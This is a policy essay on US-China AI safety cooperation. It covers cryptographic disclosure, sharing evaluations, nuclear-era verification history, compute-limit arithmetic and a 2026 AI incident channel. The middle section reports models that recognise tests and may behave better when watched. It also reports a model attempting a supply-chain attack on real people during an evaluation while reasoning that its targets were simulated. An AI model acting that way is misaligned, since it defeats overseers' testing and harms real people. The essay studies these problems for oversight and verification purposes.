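In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the same system would not remove them. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is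 meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move to the newer standards and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The change had been several years away (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

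Defenders can do a lot with the public part of this knowledge. A bank in Shanghai needs to know that it should replace its old encryption and which new systems are safe, but it does not need to know how the attack works. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported the announcement the next morning in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026), so Chinese readers had the warning almost as soon as Americans did. In the table's terms, the companies shared a protocol and withheld the evaluation behind it.

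The separation is incomplete, though. A warning without the method is harder to check, so Chinese officials might suspect that Washington wants China to adopt a standard that American spies can break. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair makes that suspicion hard to dismiss. A capable rival can also learn from this warning, as from other safety warnings, that there is something to find. Exact discovery dates would have revealed how far ahead the American laboratories were.

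The best argument for telling rivals more is that secrecy may not last. Two companies made these discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could too. The statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs". If Chinese models are three to twelve months behind, withholding the method might keep it from them for about that long. That could be enough time for Anthropic and OpenAI to replace their encryption, but many hospitals and small governments will take longer.

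The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories. Cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attacks, so research that finds their flaws also makes the next system stronger. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the history of AES supports the argument.

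Goldwasser's advice does not settle who should be told first about a weakness in encryption. An American official may want to protect American systems before telling Beijing, and an intelligence agency may want to use the weakness. Changing the encryption later will not protect messages already intercepted and stored. Because a state can gain directly from its rival's ignorance, the two governments are unlikely to share methods of breaking encryption. They could agree to publish prompt warnings about which systems to replace, since each country depends on banks and networks connected to the other's systems.

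### Sharing tests that a model may recognise

The planned exchange on testing would have another problem even if both governments were completely honest, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

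A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI warned in April 2026 that this could make its test results unreliable. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested). Testers can accept a model that recognises every test if it behaves consistently.

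An invented example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary runs but in only 1 percent of the runs it believes are tests. If it holds that belief in 96 percent of test runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

of them, and will underestimate the real rate by a factor of about seven. If the model behaves the same either way, they will see the true 10 percent. Knowing how often a model suspects a test therefore does not reveal how misleading the test is. Considering the possibility is also weaker than believing it.

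In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

This uncertainty would add to the distrust between rivals. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had passed a dangerous-capabilities test, Washington would want to know whether the model had recognised the test and whether its developer had trained it to. Beijing could ask the same about American models. Sharing the test in advance would make both problems worse, because a developer could train on it and the model might then recognise it. This risk does not fit neatly into any of the four in the Bucknall table, because the shared test could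 lose its value even if the rival learned no secret and planted no backdoor.

Rivals could share the testing software but keep the questions private. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure environments that let people evaluate models without revealing the test data. The software is already public in several cases, and it reveals much less than the questions do. Whether a rival would trust the results depends on verification. Keeping the questions private also doesn't solve the whole problem, since a model may recognise a test because the situation seems artificial.

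The oversight methods used alongside the tests are changing too. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. A list of best practices from early 2027 could give false confidence a year later, so Washington and Beijing would need to keep comparing methods.

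Rivals can easily share some lessons from a safety test without sharing the test itself. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people, which means it tried to tamper with software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in cases where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would suffer.

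They recommend that testers treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. A Chinese laboratory could adopt that rule without seeing any British test or American model. The rule is a protocol in Bucknall's sense, and it came from an evaluation that Britain might never have let a rival join.

The incident also shows a gap in the sabotage rating. Bucknall and colleagues considered what a hostile partner might do during a joint test, but here the AI agent caused the danger. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of the tests and a review of their design. AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October.

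Britain and the United States are allies, and neither had much reason to suspect the other of ordering the attack. If an agent in a joint American and Chinese test attacked a company in either country, investigators would have to work out whether the model had acted on its own or one of the partners had directed it. The governments would need to agree beforehand on who could stop the test and who would keep the records. Until they do, they would be wiser to compare testing procedures than to run dangerous tests together.

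## Checking that agreements are kept, from nuclear tests to AI training

Two governments can compare testing procedures without much trust, but limiting what each may build is harder because neither will hold back for long unless it can see the other doing the same. The longest attempt to leave verification to scientists began in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force 32 years later.

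### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both blocs study how to detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). He later agreed, but Moscow regarded the study as a formality before a treaty, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty could work.

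The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) consider it the first time that governments gave a group of scientists an independent negotiating task. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told his experts to treat it as "a purely scientific technical job" and did not expect them to need political guidance. The United States sent three scientists as delegates, with a few junior diplomats to advise them. The Soviet team included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat who never spoke in the formal sessions but played a crucial part in deciding the Eastern position.

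The American government did not entirely believe its own description of the panel as dealing only in facts. It still took opinions into account, picking scientists from the middle of the domestic argument over a test ban and leaving out the best-known opponent, Edward Teller. Dulles's experts also had orders to include China in any monitoring system, but because Washington did not recognise the Chinese government, they had to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming the country.

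Much of the physics was uncontroversial. An explosion in the air gives off sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris, and sound also travels well through the sea. A deep underground explosion may release nothing but seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too. The experts planned to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every station should record a push first, whereas an earthquake should register as a pull at some stations. To test this idea they had data from a single contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

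The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, depended on the smallest explosion the system had to detect. The conference discussed three networks, and the Western scientists made their own estimates of how well each could detect underground explosions.

| Network | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet** | 100 to 110 | Identifies 5 percent of 1-kiloton explosions, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 90 percent at 20 |
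| **American** | About 650 | Identifies 90 percent of 1-kiloton explosions |
| **British** | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 on ships | Recognises 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

The experts could not determine by measurement which of the three networks was good enough, because that depended on how much a country could learn from a secret 2-kiloton test and how much its rival would mind. James Fisk, who led the Western team, tried desperately to find out whether Washington could accept the risk in the British plan, but got no answer. He suggested describing all three networks in the report. The Soviet side would accept only one, and on 11 August the experts settled on the British plan. In doing so, they chose an acceptable level of risk on behalf of their governments, which many of the Western scientists seem to have realised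 only around then.

The experts refused to discuss some matters because they were political. The head of the Soviet team, Yevgeni Fedorov, thought one or two foreigners at each control post would be enough, but the Western scientists would not discuss staffing. That left the question to the diplomats, who could not agree on it. The N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that by February 1959 the Soviet Union was objecting to international staff even at posts in India, Sweden and Mexico. The experts also left the rules for on-site inspection vague. They expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to look like 5-kiloton explosions, and wrote that the control organisation "can" send inspectors to the sites of such events, but did not decide whether it must.

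### How new data and muffled explosions reopened the findings

The experts announced that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, and diplomats began to negotiate a treaty on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had carried out a series of tests called Hardtack II, some of them underground. Based on the results, the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart, Tsarapkin, on 5 January 1959 that the agreed network would work reliably only down to about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions.

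A theory from Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, suggested that detecting tests could be even harder. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. At the 1958 conference the physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a test ban, had presented a paper that claimed to prove that a blast could not be muffled this way. A year later he helped Latter present the theory to the Soviet delegation. Bethe thought the Russians seemed stunned that Americans believed them capable of cheating on such a scale. They conceded the theory was valid but pointed out that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

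Some Soviet objections to the new data were legalistic. Moscow refused to consider the Hardtack results because the seismometers were not the models the conference had specified. Other objections were reasonable. Fewer than thirty of the stations had calibrated their instruments well enough, and the American average included stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. A joint technical group met late in 1959 but could not agree, and its report had separate American, British and Soviet annexes.

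More equipment could have fixed much of the problem. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposed about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. But that would have put many more foreign instruments on Soviet soil. The argument narrowed to how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow. In 1961 the Americans wanted twenty and the Soviets offered three. By early 1963 the Americans wanted eight to ten and the Soviets offered two to three, and they never agreed on a number. That year the three governments settled for a ban that exempted underground tests and needed no inspectors.

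Later research found that about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be mistaken for explosions, where Romney had expected 100 to 500. Judging by the first movement of the ground proved unreliable, but seismologists got better results by comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that pass through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s scientists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The 170-post network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that.

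Officials in 1959 could not have known this, so they would have had to sign a treaty on the expectation that seismology would improve, as the Soviet scientists had been predicting. Better data might still not have been enough, because support in the US Senate for a complete ban was probably too weak in 1963, however many inspections Moscow accepted. This fits Gallagher's view of verification as a political problem.

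### American instruments at the Soviet test site

In July 1986 American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, rather than the US government, had arranged the project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two organisations planned three stations near each country's test site. The instruments measured the background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which outsiders had previously had to guess.

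The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985. When it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their equipment during the explosions, so the stations never became an independent check on Soviet weapons tests. Still, Moscow had allowed foreign stations near its most sensitive site after arguing for decades that such stations were a cover for spying.

The local rock mattered because of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking it. Seismologists estimate the size, or yield, of an explosion from its magnitude, *m*. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that researchers later worked out, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

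Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site would have had a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would have converted that to about 470 kilotons, three times the limit, because the hard rock in Kazakhstan transmits the signal better. American agencies corrected for the difference, but they argued for years about how large the correction should be, and a charge of cheating depended on the answer.

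The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields at the test site using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets had objected that such close access would let Americans spy on their nuclear secrets but dropped the objection before the trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

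The trials were called the Joint Verification Experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats resolve their dispute over procedures. The scientists decided to compare methods on real bombs. The United States set one off in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides measured the yield of each explosion at the site and compared the results with distant seismic readings. President Reagan announced in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive.

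The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX to seismic monitoring partly for policy reasons. CORRTEX requires advance notice and a hole beside the bomb, so it can measure a declared test but cannot detect a secret one. It therefore suited a treaty that limited the size of tests but was of little use for a complete ban, which the administration opposed. Seismic stations would have been more useful for verifying a ban.

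In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement and seismic monitoring of tests above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September. The experiment had given the negotiators procedures that both sides had tried, and had removed Washington's stated reason for delay. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, probably mattered at least as much, since they made the experiment possible.

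Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI verification. It is a good precedent for joint research but a weaker one for limits on AI, because the scientists had to measure only one number, for a kind of weapon both countries had already mastered, and neither country badly wanted to exceed the limit.

### Why inspection can ruin the agreement it protects

The Soviet fear of spies was partly an excuse, but it also reflected a real problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though matching each other's buildup leaves them roughly where they started, with less money. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is monitoring. A state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it. If the state can't safely reveal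 enough to reassure its rival, the agreement fails even though both sides want it.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which inspectors had to catch a cheat more than a third of the time, illustrates this. Suppose better inspection also exposes more secrets, which lowers each state's payoff by 4*d*, where *d* is the chance of catching a cheat. Each state then gets 3 − 4*d* from mutual restraint, which is more than the 1 it gets without an agreement only if *d* is below one half. An agreement can therefore work if inspectors catch between a third and a half of cheats.

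If a secret lead is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors need to catch more than 78 percent of violations. But neither state can tolerate a detection rate *d* above 50 percent, so there is no deal. A less revealing instrument could make a deal possible. If exposure reduces each state's payoff by only 2*d*, both states are better off with an agreement at any *d* below 100 percent.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence for the trade-off in the Cold War, in the great powers' arms race between the world wars, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors were in Iraq to look for banned weapons, but American intelligence reportedly used their work to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of the organisations that protected him. A government in Saddam's position could reasonably fear inspectors even if it had no banned weapons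 left.

The theory is difficult to apply because a government planning to cheat would also complain about spying, and outsiders cannot easily tell which complaints are sincere. How much a state will reveal also changes. Moscow accepted CORRTEX at its test site even though the method was no less intrusive than before. Vaynman's later work examines this kind of change. Uncertainty from domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

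Designers can also build instruments that reveal less. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, which became known as black boxes. A seismometer records how the ground moves and very little else. The governments took the idea seriously but failed to agree on how many stations to install. The Americans wanted about seven in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three.

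AI looks hard to limit by agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that a technology is difficult to limit when inspectors cannot easily tell its military use from its civilian use, and when it is so widespread in both that an inspection reveals much beyond what is being checked. The same chips can train a weapon's software or train and run a chatbot, and a single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

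### What inspectors could check in AI

Most proposals for limiting AI focus on computers because a dangerous model is hard to define in law in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that a direct ban on dangerous development is not feasible while people understand the dangers so poorly. It instead proposes ways to ensure that nobody uses AI chips for forbidden large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude computers too weak for such a run, which would exempt nearly everyone from further checks, and then check what the remaining computers are being used for.

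The table sets out four kinds of claim that a government might want to check.

| Claim | Main methods | Maturity in 2025–26 | What a check might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A country has a certain number of AI chips** | Sales records, serial numbers, location checks | Partly usable, but weak against smuggling and undeclared stocks | Military buyers, supply routes |
| **A data centre has the declared size** | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | The most mature, at least for very large sites | Security arrangements, possible targets |
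| **A training run stayed under a limit** | Computer logs, sensors on chips and cables, repeating parts of the run | Designs and early prototypes | Training methods, customers' data |
| **A particular model passed a test** | Digital fingerprints, sealed testing environments | Fingerprints are routine; sealed environments are not safe against a state that owns the hardware | Model weights, test questions |

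Chips are a good place to start because very few factories can make the best ones. A trusted computer can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the computer. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Virginia, but not which building it is in.

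Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Outsiders already track them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, draws on public databases of chip owners and of the biggest sites. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A device on the network cables could detect a large training run from the volume of traffic, without anybody reading the data, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate users.

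Combining several checks can make detection likely even if each check is fairly weak. If six independent checks each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88 percent. But a state that controls the building, the staff and the power supply might defeat several checks at once. The checks would then not be independent, and the chance of detection would be lower. Engineers also have not yet built some of the technology or tested it against attacks by a hostile government.

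Claims about a model need a different kind of check. A developer can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish it without revealing the model. A rival could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed a test. Running the test is harder, because the developer wants to hide the weights and the tester wants to hide the questions. Some processors have a sealed area where the test could run, which even the computer's owner should not be able to read. But in October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from such processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a government checking on a rival has to assume the rival has.

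Inspectors could check compliance in person. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would check safety practices and measurements such as how the company divides its computing power. An American evaluator could do this in San Francisco, but a Chinese official with the same access would learn a good deal about how to build the next Claude, which is an example of the Coe–Vaynman problem.

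### A limit on training compute after one year

Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40 percent of that. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so a company that wanted to reach the limit in that time would need

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

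With cooling and other equipment, these chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough to power a small city. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. Inspectors would therefore be looking for about one chip in 500, probably gathered in a few conspicuous places.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same model would need only about 5,400 chips a year later. Those chips would draw less than 8 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do, and a cheat willing to spend six months on training could use 2,700 of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, of roughly three- or fourfold a year.

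| Chips needed for the same result in 90 days | Sixfold improvement a year | Threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| **After one year** | 5,400 | 11,000 |
| **After two years** | 900 | 3,600 |

Nuclear test bans became easier to verify over time because detection instruments improved while the bombs gave off much the same signal. Limits on AI training compute are harder to verify because developers need less compute each year to get the same result. It is as if a country could learn as much each year from a nuclear explosion one-sixth the size of the previous year's.

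Limits of 10^26 operations may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written in December, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time (Kaplan, 2026). He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. This is a concern for verifying a treaty from a distance, because if outsiders misjudged a company in San Francisco that publishes a great deal about its models, they are unlikely to do better with a secretive laboratory in China.

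Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 operations would miss some powerful models, and that such a rule had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the figure the European Union's AI Act already uses. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations really bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since Anthropic had said only "most".

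That reply is fair, and compute limits can still be useful. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory with 32,000 chips and the newest methods will beat one with 5,400 and the same methods, so a limit can slow the most advanced models even if it cannot keep last year's abilities out of reach. But the figures rule out a fixed limit. To hold abilities constant at the sixfold rate, a limit that began at 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after a year. Anthropic's tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress at that rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate.

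Lowering the limit makes verification more intrusive. A 90-day training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 3,200 chips, so to catch the same cheat, inspectors would have to enter many more data centres, most of them used legitimately. Each government would therefore risk more by letting inspectors in.

Another possibility is to limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to improve its models, whatever the size of any single run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work for auditors. They give an example in which the share used for research into new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. That is precise enough to confirm the cut in their example but far too imprecise to rule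 out a secret training run, because 6 percent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips.

Governments could also limit the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so a limit on it would not go out of date in the same way. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay within the limit and make the model much more capable afterwards. A rival would also need to run the unfinished model on an agreed set of texts to check its loss, and few governments would let a competitor do that.

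## Warning a rival about accidents

An incident channel requires much less of a government than an inspection, because each side decides what to tell the other. This makes it one of the easiest safety agreements for rivals to sign. But such a channel can easily go unused, because someone has to know when to call, and the person at the other end has to answer and believe the message.

For a channel to work, the two governments need to agree on what kind of event calls for a message, who sends and receives it, what it must contain and how soon it must arrive. They also need some idea of what happens next, which could be a reply, a joint inquiry or nothing. Three Cold War arrangements settled different parts of this list.

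### What Washington and Moscow set up

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his own reports home by commercial telegram. He later remembered handing them to a bicycle messenger and hoping the young man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. The hotline carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and left less room for misunderstanding. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to catch equipment failures before a crisis.

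The 1963 memorandum did not specify when leaders had to send a message or what it had to contain, so they could use the hotline to make threats as well as to explain their actions. They exchanged about twenty messages during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

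In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions with agreed codes, and it barred them from aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Each navy also had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that would endanger shipping. Complaints went through naval attachés, and delegations of officers met every year to review the incidents.

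The yearly reviews are the most useful part for designers of AI channels to copy. They continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. The 1985 meeting was delayed after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but it still took place. Naval officers on both sides had crews to protect, and they could discuss a near miss without their leaders having to comment on it.

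The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations, though. In February 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow thought the warships had no right to pass through its territorial waters. The navies had agreed on how to avoid accidents but not on where ships could go.

The most complete arrangement is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came out of the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Soviet officials announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off that morning at a power station in Sweden. By late September, governments meeting in Vienna had adopted the convention.

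The convention requires a country to send a warning when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The country must notify those at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later ones cover the probable cause, the material released, the weather and the measures taken to protect people. Every member names a contact point that is available day and night.

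The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and its members never agreed on how much radiation makes one reportable. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The duty to report also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers promised to report only voluntarily.

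A government that hides a large release of radiation can expect foreign instruments to expose it within days, so it has a good reason to disclose the accident. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may also leave traces, but they can be much harder to attribute to a particular laboratory or country.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

Washington and Beijing set up a similar hotline between their presidents in 1998 and agreed to regular talks on military safety at sea. The hotline has a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok.

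On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held all 24 for 11 days. American officials spent the first hours calling Chinese counterparts who did not answer.

By 2023 the American and Chinese defence ministries had their own telephone link. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and said a few days later that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

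The equipment worked in 2023, so the explanation must lie with the people using it. One possibility is that Chinese officials are not allowed to speak to foreigners about a crisis until the leadership has agreed on a position. Nobody would then have permission to take a call in the first hours, when it is most useful. This fits the 2001 collision quite well, but it fits the balloon affair less well, because the ministry refused openly and gave a political reason. Washington saw the call as a way to calm things down, while Beijing would have seen taking it as a favour to a government that had just shot down a Chinese aircraft.

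Chinese officials and scholars also object to making encounters safer at all. They have compared crisis rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. This is the risk compensation argument again, with the United States as the driver. American ships and planes patrol near the Chinese coast far more often than Chinese ones patrol near America's, so safety rules mostly protect American patrols. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to avoid accidents was for other countries' ships and aircraft to stay away.

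By 1972 the Soviet navy, by contrast, sailed all over the world, and Soviet and American ships followed each other, so the rules protected both fleets. The rules also gave the Soviet navy equal status with the American one, which Moscow valued. Where the two sides' interests differed, as in the Black Sea in 1988, Soviet captains behaved much as Chinese pilots do.

The seat-belt objection probably explains the dangerous encounters better than the unanswered calls. The two militaries agreed on rules of behaviour for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. If Beijing wants the patrols to stop, some danger is useful to it, and a better hotline will not change that.

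AI accidents are different, because China gains little from the chance that an American model might get loose in Chinese networks. But a Chinese official could still see an alert line as protection that lets American companies race ahead, with their government calling China when something goes wrong. Trump's reluctance to add safeguards makes that view more plausible.

### The AI incident channel of 2026

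On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The United States had kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing had not yet accepted it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

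Beijing accepted within a week. The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The two texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes side by side, are nearly identical. Both announce "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the slightly looser "AI-related incidents".

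Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so the American wording, taken literally, would cover almost nothing. The mismatch is probably harmless given how the White House uses the term, but it would be wise to fix it before two duty officers have to decide whether a failure qualifies.

The larger gap is that neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Some people had already compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is fair in one respect, since the hotline had no rule for when to use it either. But the hotline connected two leaders who could judge for themselves when to write, while an AI alert would probably start with an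 engineer in a company, who needs such a rule.

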